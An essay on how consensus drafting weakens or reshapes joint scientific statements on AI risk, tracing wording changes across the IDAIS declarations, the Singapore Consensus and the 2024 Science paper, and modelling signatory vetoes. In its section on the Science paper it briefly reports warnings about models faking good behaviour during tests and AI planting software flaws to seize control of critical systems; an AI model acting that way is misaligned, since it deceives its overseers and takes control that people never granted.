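# How consensus drafting dilutes and shapes joint scientific statements on AI risk

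## Joint scientific statements on AI risk and how they are written

In joint scientific statements on AI risk, researchers from different institutions, and often from rival companies and countries, set out together how dangerous they think advanced artificial intelligence is and what governments and developers should do about it. These statements have appeared regularly since 2023. Most are written by consensus drafting, in which every named endorser, or nearly every one, must be willing to accept the text. Endorsers have to put their names to the same sentences even though they disagree, sometimes widely, about the size of the danger.

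A recent example comes from a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. The participants included Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, both winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, also attended. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that these scientists and a group of governance experts drafted and signed a consensus statement in three days. They warned that non-state actors with very little capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse of AI was not far behind. The full text, available in English and in an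 official Chinese translation in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is about 1,500 words long in English and lists six priorities for each danger. Some of these priorities are quite pointed. For example, the signatories agreed that thresholds for delaying a model's release should rest on "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

### The main documents

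The London meeting was the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series in which Chinese and Western scientists meet and issue signed statements. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang convened the first near Oxford in October 2023, and meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai followed. The Safe AI Forum organises the series. It began as a project of the American non-profit FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Nineteen people signed the first statement, which Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories for Shanghai in 2025.

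Several of the same people appear on the other documents. Bengio, Yao, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 22 co-authors published a paper on managing extreme AI risks in the journal *Science* in May 2024. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a periodic assessment of the evidence. The British government led 28 countries and the European Union in launching it, according to IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*. The Singapore Consensus is a pair of reports from 2025 and 2026 on priorities for technical safety research. The short open letters date from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked for a pause in training the largest models, and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, published a single sentence on the risk of extinction.

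These texts differ in length, purpose, who drafted them, and how much the other participants could change the draft. Most of the longer ones come from one of two drafting methods or a mixture of both.

### Workshop drafting

In workshop drafting, people negotiate a text together in person, under a deadline. IDAIS works this way. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, gives the fullest description of how such a meeting should run. Fynn Heide was also the press contact for the first IDAIS meeting, signed its statement and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so the guide is probably a fair indication of what the organisers were aiming for. It is much weaker evidence of what happened at the meetings, because Guest, Aird and Heide wrote it before most of them took place and said they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues. They drew instead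 on the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms; the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA; a series of workshops on AI ethics; and handbooks on track II diplomacy, which means unofficial talks between people from countries or groups in conflict.

The process starts with choosing whom to invite. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to pick people who want to solve the problem, follow the norms of the event and will look beyond official positions. They also favoured inviting people from several countries, though they conceded that a wider group finds it harder to agree. Organisers therefore do a good deal of consensus-building before drafting begins, by not inviting the people least likely to agree.

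The participants then discuss the issues. In Venice in September 2024, they spent the first day on early-warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, and IDAIS says these discussions became the basis of the statement. Facilitators can steer such a discussion in three ways, according to a scheme that Guest and colleagues adapted from Peter Jones, a scholar and practitioner of track II diplomacy. They can supply concepts and findings that some participants lack, point out that two people are talking past each other, or comment on how the meeting is going. Jones once worked with two groups who each believed that their own side's politics was messy and the other side's orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. He broke the deadlock by pointing this out.

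If participants still cannot agree, the organisers can hand the question to a working group. A smaller group can talk more easily, and the organisers can choose members who know the subject or who get on well. One of Jones's examples is a group of Indian and Pakistani submariners, who might find common ground that the full delegations could not. The guide does not discuss how this affects the drafting of a text, where the small group's wording becomes the version that everyone else has to argue against.

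The meeting schedule sets the deadline for agreeing on a statement. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists discussed risks and possible regulation on the first day and ended with a set of "red lines", things that no AI system should do. On the second day they presented these to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports that participants in Venice spent the first half of the meeting on the statement, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. When such an audience is due the next morning, a participant who wants another week to consider a clause is in a weak position, but so is everyone who needs that participant's signature by evening.

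It is unclear how strictly the deadline limits drafting, since some of the work may happen before or after the meeting. A large group would struggle to write a text as long and orderly as the London statement from nothing in three days, so somebody may well have arrived with a draft or an outline. Guest and colleagues expected organisers to bring specific proposals, provided that participants could still "meaningfully shape the results". The first IDAIS group met earlier in October 2023, and its statement came out on the 31st, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. That interval left time for changes, but the organisers have not published drafts that would show whether anyone made them.

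Translation can also change a statement. Guest and colleagues warned that some AI safety terms have different nuances in English and Chinese, and they suggested shared glossaries. In the closing lines of the London statement, the English version says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese version says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This seems very unlikely to be deliberate, but the two audiences are reading different figures in what is supposed to be one agreed text.

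Participants have said little in public about the drafting. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting and signed its statement, found "remarkable agreement" there on safety and on the red lines. Zhang has said that governments, including China's, use the IDAIS statements as a credible reference in making policy. Both men had signed, and both were describing outcomes. Ord's remark is consistent with participants having agreed from the start or having spent a day finding sentences they could agree on. Part of the silence is deliberate, because Guest and colleagues recommended the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule lets people speak freely and stops a good proposal from becoming controversial because of who made it, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out who asked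 for a clause to be removed.

What IDAIS became is in some tension with the guide. Guest and colleagues wanted a spirit of "collaborative truth-seeking" and did not want the event to feel like a negotiation. They expected much of the influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations afterwards. They treated a public readout as optional, and it could even list the topics on which the group had failed to agree. Participants have to do more to produce a statement that everyone signs. They must settle its wording as well as the facts before the meeting ends, and because their interests differ, this involves negotiation.

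Organisers can run nearly the same meeting without that pressure. In December 2024 the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and a Singaporean partner held a closed workshop on AI safety testing for more than 20 specialists from over six countries, also under the Chatham House Rule. The hosts published a readout of "some common views" and told readers not to assume that the participants endorsed the whole summary. Participants did not have to accept every line, so they had little reason to fight over any one of them.

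### Circulated drafting

In the other method, a small committee writes a full consultation draft, sends it to the others for comment, and revises it over several rounds. The Singapore reports are a convenient example because both contain a section on process.

An Expert Planning Committee of eight drafted the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Its members included Bengio, Russell, Zhang and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute. The committee synthesised proposals from the International AI Safety Report and at least thirteen other research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the companies' priorities were in the material before their staff commented on it. The report covers technical research but not policy research. If the committee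 set that limit at the start, as seems likely, it avoided many possible disagreements.

The committee sent the draft to all conference participants. More than 100 people from 11 countries then met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss it, and the writers revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments. Five writing coordinators managed the text, including two from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The report came out on 8 May.

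The 2026 edition began as an update of the 2025 text. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the draft went to a Steering Committee of 14 and to all participants, more than 100 people from 13 countries met on 18–19 May, and further rounds of feedback followed before publication in July. The division of labour was more explicit than in 2025, with three lead writers working within a group of seven writing coordinators, supported by a secretariat. Some contributors also took on more central roles. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, was listed as an individual contributor in 2025 and sat on the Steering Committee in 2026.

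In a workshop, an objection stops the discussion until the group has dealt with it, but in circulated drafting, a sentence that someone dislikes stays unless the writers decide to change it. A participant who sends no comment has in effect let it through. An update strengthens this tendency because passages kept from the earlier edition are already in the text. Both process sections describe the result as "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", but neither gives a threshold for broad consensus or a rule for choosing between incompatible comments, so the committee and the writers made those decisions.

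They also had a reason to want agreement. Shortly after the first Singapore report appeared, Tegmark, a committee member and writing coordinator, told Euronews (2025) that the AI summit in Paris that February had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that the Singapore government "was clever to say yes, there is an agreement". His remarks show that one of the writing coordinators saw the existence of a consensus as part of the message, though they don't show that anybody smoothed over an objection.

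The two methods overlap in practice. The Singapore participants met in person, and an IDAIS text may well circulate before or after the meeting. The methods differ in whether everyone at the meeting must approve the final wording, which depends on what their names on the published text will mean.

### Four ways of attaching a name

A signatory endorses the whole text as their own view. People who sign a text they helped to negotiate, as at IDAIS, have the most power over individual sentences, because each can refuse to sign during drafting unless a clause changes. The strength of this signatory veto varies a good deal from person to person. A statement by Chinese and Western scientists would lose much of its point without Yao or Bengio, whereas the doctoral student who signed several IDAIS statements could presumably have left without endangering any of them. Involvement also varies. Hinton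 joined the Venice meeting remotely, according to Portside's *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article. The *Science* paper's co-authors were in a similar position to the IDAIS signatories, since scientific journals expect every author to approve the final version.

The organisers of an open letter, by contrast, write the text themselves, perhaps after consulting a few people, and then invite others to sign it. Nearly everyone invited can only sign or decline, and a scientist who declines because one phrase seems too strong doesn't change the wording. Signatories do have some collective influence before the invitation goes out, because organisers who hope for particular names will write something those people can accept. The same researcher can help negotiate one statement and sign another as a fixed text, and the signature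 looks the same on both. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped negotiate the first IDAIS statement and also signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes.

The Singapore reports list their participants as contributors, meaning people named for input to a text who need not agree with all of it. A contributor can comment, argue and offer better wording, and a well-argued comment from someone who knows the subject may carry a lot of weight. But a threat to withdraw has little force when the list has more than a hundred names and the text does not depend on any one of them. The committee members and lead writers are also listed as contributors, in separate groups at the head of the list, but they obviously have far more power, so it would be a mistake to count all the names as equal endorsements.

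Reviewers have the weakest formal position under chair's discretion, where they advise and the chair and writers decide the text. The International AI Safety Report works this way. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it, and a disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported it. Advisers can argue against a sentence but cannot block it, and in exchange nobody can hold them to it. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) described the interim edition as "apparently developed by consensus". That is a natural impression of a report with contributors from 30 countries, but the disclaimer does not provide for consensus.

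### Employers and governments

Scientists rarely sign purely as private individuals, because their names appear beside those of their employers. The IDAIS lists include Sam Bowman of Anthropic (Venice and Shanghai), the head of research at ByteDance and the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (both Beijing). Someone in such a post has to consider whether a sentence describes their company as reckless, commits it to something expensive or helps a competitor. Some clauses plainly suit people in that position. For example, the Venice signatories wanted countries to be able to communicate about risks without making companies share proprietary information with competitors, according to the article in Portside. The published text does not show whether an employee of an AI company asked for this clause.

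The usual remedy is a notice that contributors' views are their own and do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations. Both Singapore reports carry one. This makes it easier for staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Huawei or Alibaba to appear on the same list. An employer can still refuse to let its staff attend, and Guest and colleagues thought this likely where a company feared that its staff would give away technical know-how to rivals.

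Governments constrain participants less evenly. Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer links to their government, on average, than their American counterparts, and thought this might limit what the Chinese participants could say. The IDAIS signatories include staff of state-funded institutes and Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat and foreign ministry official. Critics at home may accuse American participants of dealing with an adversary, and officials may take their statement for unauthorised foreign policy. In an earlier case, the Johnson administration kept the Pugwash meetings at a distance for fear of political attack.

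Even the word "safety" is hard to agree on. Chatham House pointed out that China's approach defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security, while Canada, the United States, Britain and the EU start from rights and democratic values. Scientists from these places can agree more easily on technical claims about what a model does than on which harms a government should prevent.

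Governments benefit from the unofficial status of these meetings because participants can explore where policies might overlap while officials keep "total deniability", as Edelman, a former official, put it in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). The scientists lack this protection because their names are on the statements. Their signatures can also matter at home long after the meeting. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts the presence of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley and on the extinction statement among the steps that led to China's own AI safety body. This influence gives scientists a reason to sign, but also a reason to consider who else will read each clause.

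## What it means for drafting to dilute a text

Drafting dilutes a text when it removes content because people need to agree, rather than because of better evidence. Scientists who have to think about employers, governments and rivals will sometimes ask for softer wording, and critics may then complain that the drafters watered the statement down.

A claim's content is what it rules out, an idea the philosopher Karl Popper used to compare scientific theories. The sentence "AI will do most office work by 2030" rules out every future in which people still do most of it that year. If a drafter changes "will" to "may", the sentence fits almost any future. One claim is weaker than another if it rules out only part of what the other rules out.

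Recommendations rule out certain conduct. If scientists ask companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, a company that spends a fifth has fallen short, but if they ask for "substantial" spending, the same company can say it has complied.

Sometimes neither the draft nor the final text is weaker. Suppose a draft requires developers to register every AI model, and the final text requires them to register only the most powerful models, along with their training data. The final text exempts less powerful models but requires more from developers of the most powerful ones. Whether it lost anything important depends on which models are dangerous, and comparing the wording can't show that.

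### Diluted compared with what?

Comparing a finished statement with its first draft is a simple way to measure dilution, and easy to check if the draft was kept, but it can exaggerate how much was lost. A first draft is often one person's work. If the drafter expected cuts and asked for more than anyone wanted, almost any finished statement will look diluted by comparison.

The median signatory's view is a better baseline for the effects of agreement. This signatory is the person in the middle when the group is ranked by how strong a claim each would make if writing alone. If the published claim is weaker than that person's, at least half the group believes something stronger than it signed. Organisers could find the median with a private poll before drafting starts, but those behind the main AI statements do not seem to have published one. An outside survey is a rough substitute. *Managing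 AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) made recommendations that closely matched the most popular policies in a May 2023 expert survey, according to TIME. This suggests that the paper was near the middle of expert opinion, though it doesn't show what each author would have written alone.

Readers usually care most about what the evidence supports, but this baseline is the hardest to apply because the signatories disagree about the evidence.

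Whether a clause counts as diluted can depend on which of the three baselines is used. Suppose five scientists start from a draft that asks companies to spend half of their research budgets on safety. Privately they favour 10, 20, 33, 40 and 50 per cent, and they settle on a third. The final clause is weaker than the draft but matches what the median scientist wanted. If the evidence shows only that companies spend far too little, the clause is also more precise than the evidence supports.

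The same paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues provides a real example. In October 2023 they compared AI with medicines, finance and nuclear energy, and wrote that "no comparable governance frameworks are currently in place for AI". *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the version published in *Science* in May 2024 (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), described frameworks for AI as "far less developed". The later wording rules out less, since it allows that some comparable framework exists. The text lost content, but the change looks like a correction given the evidence. China's rules on AI chatbots had come into force in August 2023, as TIME pointed out when the first version appeared, and by May 2024 the authors could also cite an American executive order and the EU's AI Act. It is unclear what the median author thought in October, though Lan Xue, a co-author who heads an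 institute for AI governance at Tsinghua, surely knew about the Chinese rules.

### Hedges, cuts and corrections

One way to tell dilution from ordinary editing is to ask whether a single author with the same beliefs, evidence and word limit would have made the same change. If so, the need for agreement did not cause it. Correcting a mistake is clearly ordinary editing by this test, even though it often removes content.

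Hedging is harder to judge because readers see the same "may" whether the writer thinks an outcome has a 30 per cent chance, which the word conveys accurately, or a 95 per cent chance, which it understates. In 2023 Bengio and colleagues wrote that advanced autonomous AI "will pose unprecedented control challenges", and in 2024 that AI "may soon pose" them. A careful author working alone might well have made the same change, because it is hard to be certain about systems that nobody has built. The 2024 wording expresses less certainty about the outcome, but the added "soon" makes it slightly more definite about the timing.

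Shortening a text can remove a great deal even when nobody objects to its content. AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, has an entry on the first IDAIS statement (2023), in which the signatories asked developers and governments to devote a third of AI research spending to safety. The entry's opening summary mentions only a call to "increase investments". No signatory asked AGORA to drop the number, which was left out to make the text shorter.

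The *Science* paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), shows the same effect on a larger scale. Its authors released two versions. The printed article is four pages long, according to Oxford's publication record, and the longer authors' version has several passages that the printed one lacks. One is a warning that AI systems could plant security flaws in software and later use them to control the computers behind banking, the media and the armed forces. Another is a paragraph on how present harms, such as discrimination, and future ones often share solutions.

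In one place the cut also changed the explanation for why institutions would rely on AI. In the longer version, companies, governments and militaries "might be forced" to do so because they would otherwise lose to competitors. In the printed article, they may hand over important roles "in the name of efficiency". A co-author probably didn't object to the passage about competition, because the authors were willing to publish it in the longer version. A reader who had seen only the printed article and an earlier draft might suspect such an objection. The recommendations are almost word for word the same in both versions.

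### A five-part check for recommendations

Specificity is the degree to which a recommendation makes clear who must do what, how much, by when and on what trigger. A simple way to check it is to give each of these five details one point if it is clear, half a point if it is partial and zero if it is missing.

The table applies it to two recommendations from 2024. In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to make developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems, give outside auditors "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The auditors would also be able to fine-tune the model, or train it further, to find hidden abilities. The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), proposed a series of global funds for safety research.

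| Question | Auditor access (*Science*) | Research funds (Venice) |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | 1: regulators require it and frontier developers grant it | ½: "States, philanthropists, corporations and experts", with no division of the cost |
| What? | 1: access for external auditors | 1: funds for independent research on safety and verification |
| How much? | 1: on-site, white-box and fine-tuning access | ½: "a significant fraction" of global AI research and development spending |
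| By when? | ½: from the start of a model's development, but with no deadline for the rule itself | 0 |
| On what trigger? | ½: the developer works on frontier AI, with no exact threshold | 0 |
| **Total** | **4** | **2** |

The scores are rough, and another reader could reasonably move either total by half a point. They also don't measure how much a recommendation would require. A demand that every AI company publish its safety budget by 1 March each year would score well but require very little. The check is most useful for comparing versions of the same recommendation, because a missing number or deadline is easy to spot and hard to explain as a matter of style.

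### How the *Science* paper changed

The paper by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others is probably the best public record of changes to a joint text on AI risk. CHAI's *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), a notice from the Berkeley centre that Russell founded, describes the first version as a consensus paper and dates it to 24 October 2023. That version was a preprint, released before peer review, with 24 authors. The *Science* paper lists all 24, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before it came out, and adds Trevor Darrell of Berkeley.

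| Subject | Preprint, October 2023 | *Science*, May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | At least one-third of AI research budgets | The same share, for a longer list of problems | Slightly weaker |
| Access for testing | Regulators get access before deployment | External auditors get white-box access from the start of development | Stronger |
| Burden of proof | No clause | Developers must show that their plans keep risks acceptable | New |
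| Safety standards | Depend on a model's capabilities | Tighten automatically at capability milestones, and relax if progress slows | More specific |
| Registration | Models | Key information on frontier systems and their data, throughout their life cycle | Mixed |
| Liability | Harms that developers could reasonably foresee and prevent | The same, including foreseeable harms from deploying unpredictable systems | Stronger |
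| Licensing | Governments must be prepared to license exceptionally capable systems | The same | None |
| Stopping a system | Governments must be prepared to pause development | Governments must be prepared to halt development and deployment | Stronger |
| Company promises | Detailed "if-then" commitments, with independent scrutiny | The same, with the best ones informing standards for every company | Stronger |

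Under the preprint's wording on liability, companies could argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen what their models did. The version published in *Science* removes that defence by including harms "that foreseeably arise from deploying powerful AI systems whose behavior they cannot ...". A developer that knows its system is unpredictable can therefore be responsible for releasing it anyway. Bengio and colleagues also asked regulators to clarify responsibilities under "existing liability frameworks", a more modest request than a new law.

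Licensing was the proposal most likely to meet resistance. When the preprint came out, some developers and commentators warned that licences would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", since the burden would fall only on companies building the largest and most capable models. The proposal survived unchanged. It was already fairly cautious, because a government can be "prepared to license" a system without ever issuing a licence. In 2024 the authors added that governments should build these capacities "now", and extended the power to stop a system's development to cover its deployment too. The change from "pause" to "halt" matters less than it seems, since both versions let the measure end once adequate protections are ready.

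Both versions give the same timeline, asking readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical domains within this decade or the next. The 2024 version puts a new sentence before this: "We do not know for certain how the future of AI will unfold." The sentence adds no new doubt, because calling something a possibility already admits that it may not happen. The 2024 version also replaces a remark that the rate of improvement was "already staggering" with figures. Each year, investment in training the most advanced models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. The new passage is calmer but has more content, because figures can turn out to be wrong.

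A few warnings did get weaker. The authors removed deception from the list of areas in which AI was making progress, although they added a point about models faking good behaviour during tests. They also removed a blunt statement that nobody would know how to make advanced autonomous AI safe if it arrived today. They replaced it with a less striking but hardly more reassuring statement that they did not know whether technical work could solve the problems in time.

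The automatic standards show how a group can deal with disagreement without making its wording vague. The paper states openly that its measures were meant to be "politically feasible despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines". A rule that applies only when AI reaches a certain capability is weaker than the same rule applied today, because it rules out less, but it can still be precise. A sceptic who thinks the capability is decades away can accept a strict rule because they don't expect it to apply until then, while someone who expects the capability next year gets the protection they want. The paper makes a similar point about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A developer can make one more easily for a weak system than for a powerful one, so people who disagree about how advanced AI will become can still support the requirement.

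On the whole, the recommendations became stronger and more specific, and nobody withdrew. New research probably explains part of the change. The longer version cites Casper and colleagues' *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*, from January 2024, on auditor access, and a paper by Clymer and colleagues from that March on safety cases. David Krueger, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, also co-wrote both of these.

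This example does not rule out dilution by consensus drafting. Peer reviewers may have asked for more detail or more caution, and *Science* does not normally publish their reports. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also linked a separate policy supplement from the web version of their preprint, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, so a clause that looks new in 2024 may already have been in the supplement. The group was also unusual in that nobody signed as an employee of a leading AI developer, so the pressure to protect one was probably weaker than at an IDAIS meeting. A co-author's comment under the web version that the paper had "no participation from industry" is only roughly true, since the authors' declarations list several company posts, including chief technology officer of Mobileye and adviser to Google DeepMind.

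The biggest limitation is that 24 people had already agreed to the preprint. If anyone threatened to withdraw over a clause, they most likely did so before October 2023, and the authors have not published any earlier draft. Tone may have affected who signed, though the evidence is slight. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of a robotics company, had not signed the open letters earlier that year. He told TIME that he signed this paper because its cautiously optimistic tone was closer to his view. The organisers may have used that tone from the start, or they may have toned down an earlier draft for people like him.

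### One-third of the budget

The demand on research budgets is easy to trace from one document to the next because it includes a number. In the preprint, Bengio and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". They described this as comparable to spending on AI capabilities. "Comparable" is generous, because a company that spends a third on safety and the rest on capabilities is spending twice as much on capabilities.

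The first IDAIS statement came out a week later, and six of the preprint's authors signed it: Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang, Gillian Hadfield and Dawn Song. In the text CHAI published, the signatories asked leading developers to devote the same third to AI safety alone, so work on ethical use would not count. They wanted governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The IDAIS group had met earlier that month, so it is unclear which text included the figure first.

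The version in *Science* kept the share at one-third but tied it to a longer list of problems, including reducing bias and defending society against misuse, so a company could count more of its existing work toward the share. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, did not include the demand in its main list of recommendations, which addressed governments. Further down the page, Hadfield repeated the demand and said that one-third "should be the minimum".

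Four months later, the Venice signatories gave no number, writing only that their proposed funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The list of signatories in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' overview of the meetings, includes Hadfield, Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell, Zhang, Song and Xue, all of whom had signed on to the one-third figure in May.

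This looks like dilution on the median-signatory baseline, at least for those eight people, unless they changed their minds over the summer. But the two clauses ask for somewhat different things. The *Science* paper called on companies and public funders to change how they divided their own budgets, whereas the Venice signatories wanted new money for independent researchers. Giving independent researchers a tenth of the world's AI research spending might be a more radical change than having companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety work by their own staff. The change in wording also looks different on the evidence baseline. Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, which is a good reason to want much more safety research. They did not derive one-third from an estimate of what that research would cost, so a vaguer phrase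 may be closer to what anyone knew.

The one-third figure does not seem to have returned as a headline demand. The IDAIS organisers' summary of the 2025 Shanghai statement lists calls for safety assurances from developers, international red lines and research on safer ways of building AI, but no share of any budget. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, in its executive summary of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, describes the aim as investment in safety research that "keeps pace with capabilities advancement". According to the same summary, a single year's AI investment was on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy. Some scientists who supported one-third in 2023 may have doubted that safety researchers could make good use of a share of budgets growing that fast. But "keeps pace" is a much weaker demand if it refers to growth rates. A company that spends 2 per cent of its research budget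 on safety could increase all its research spending at the same rate and meet that demand while still spending 2 per cent on safety.

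## The veto of each signatory and the lowest common denominator

A joint statement can lose a figure such as one-third because one participant refuses to sign a text that includes it. When everyone must accept every clause, the strength of the text depends on its most reluctant signatory. Political scientists have studied this effect in treaties and legislatures for decades, and their models help show how far one person can weaken a text and when the others can go ahead without that person.

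### The arithmetic of unanimity

If n people decide independently whether to accept a clause, and each accepts it with probability p, the probability that all of them accept it is p^n. When p is 0.98, that probability is about 0.60 for 25 people and about 0.13 for 100. When p is 0.95, it is only about 0.28 for 25 people.

Even very agreeable people can together remove much of a long text. In a group of 25 where each person objects to one clause in fifty, a draft of 20 clauses would lose about eight. For a clause to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving in that group, each person would have to be about 99.6 per cent likely to accept it.

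Real losses should be smaller, because people's objections overlap. Scientists who have read the same papers and were chosen by the same organisers tend to dislike the same clauses. If everyone accepts 96 clauses out of 100, and each person has an even chance of rejecting each of the other four, the average person still accepts 98 per cent, as before, but about 96 clauses, instead of 60, survive a group of 25. But the group still loses the four controversial clauses, which may be the most informative.

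The arithmetic also treats each clause as fixed, but drafters can reword a clause that somebody dislikes. We need a model of bargaining to see how much the rewording weakens it.

### Seven drafters and one rule

Seven scientists are drafting a rule on when developers must hold back a dangerous AI model. The rule's strictness can range from 0 to 10, and having no text counts as 0. The scientists' preferred levels are 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Each will sign any text whose strictness is at least as close to their preferred level as 0 is.

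The drafter who wants 2 will therefore sign anything up to 4, since 4 and 0 are equally far from 2. The drafter who wants 3 will sign anything up to 6, and the other five would sign even a 10. The strongest text that all seven will sign is therefore 4, well below the 6 that the median drafter wants. The lowest common denominator is this strongest text that the most reluctant necessary signatory will accept. If the drafter who wants 2 leaves, the limit rises from 4 to 6.

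The lowest common denominator is twice as strict as the most reluctant drafter would like. That drafter compromises too, because the alternative is no text. In this model, if the others raise the most reluctant drafter's preferred strictness from 2 to 3, the limit rises from 4 to 6, just as it would if that drafter left. Persuading anyone else to want a stricter text would not change the limit.

Factual claims leave less room for compromise. Suppose the seven numbers are instead each scientist's estimate, in per cent, of the chance of a catastrophe. A scientist whose estimate is 9 per cent can honestly sign a sentence putting the risk at 2 per cent or more, but a scientist whose estimate is 2 per cent can't honestly sign one putting it at 4 per cent or more. The strongest claim all seven can honestly sign is now that the risk is at least 2 per cent. If signatories sign only what they believe,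 the need for agreement should weaken a statement's claims about the size of a danger more than its recommendations.

### The power of the first drafter

The group may settle below the limit of 4. If one person drafts the rule and the others can only accept or reject it, the drafter will propose the version closest to their own wishes that everyone will sign.

| Strictness the proposer wants | Proposal if all seven must sign | Proposal once the most reluctant drafter has left |
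|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 4 | 6 |

If the most reluctant drafter writes the statement, its strictness is 2, and six people who wanted a stricter one sign it because they prefer it to having none. The choice of writer matters even more after that drafter leaves, because the strictness can then be anything from 3 to 6.

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) used the same reasoning to compare political systems. He defined veto players as those "whose agreement is required for the change of the status quo", and argued that whoever makes the take-it-or-leave-it offer has a large advantage over the rest. By this reasoning, the US Congress has more influence over legislation than the president, who can only sign or veto the bills Congress writes. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal had already modelled control of the agenda in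 1978, and a review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, complains that Tsebelis gave them too little credit.

Writing the first draft is much less of an advantage if other people can amend it. The Clinton administration spent two years preparing a health care bill, but Tsebelis recounts that congressional committees then proposed so many contradictory changes that the project collapsed. A scientist who brings a draft to a workshop is in a similar position.

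Amending a text gets harder as more people sign it. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* (2025) explains that the organisers of a short statement for AI safety researchers could change it only after checking that every existing signatory still agreed. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.) That takes an afternoon with three signatures but is hardly worth trying with two hundred, so the first draft becomes final even if nobody intended that. Circulated drafting gives the first draft a similar advantage from the start.

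Tsebelis also showed that an extra veto player makes no difference if their views lie between those of the existing ones. In the seven-drafter example, organisers could add twenty people who want anything from 2 to 9 and the limit would still be 4, but one newcomer who wanted 1 would cut it to 2. On this model, a larger group is a problem only because it is more likely to include someone unusually reluctant.

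### Underdal's law

Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, described the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 book on fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. Under this law, if an arrangement needs the agreement of all significant parties, and they consider it only on its own merits, they will go no further than the least enthusiastic of them will accept.

Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, identified three assumptions behind the law. All the states concerned must consent, they choose by weighing the expected consequences, and each cares only about its own gains. Underdal accepted that arguments, payments and political pressure sometimes move a reluctant state, and in 1998 he added that only "pivotal" parties, those an agreement can't do without, have a veto in practice. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The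 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force after the United States had rejected it.

Hovi and Sprinz thought the law applied less widely than many scholars assumed, partly because some international bodies take votes. This objection seems to have limits. In their own figures from a database of environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus was the formal rule in 47 per cent of cases, but the parties used one or the other in 79 per cent. People who have to keep working together seem to drift towards consensus even when their rules don't require it.

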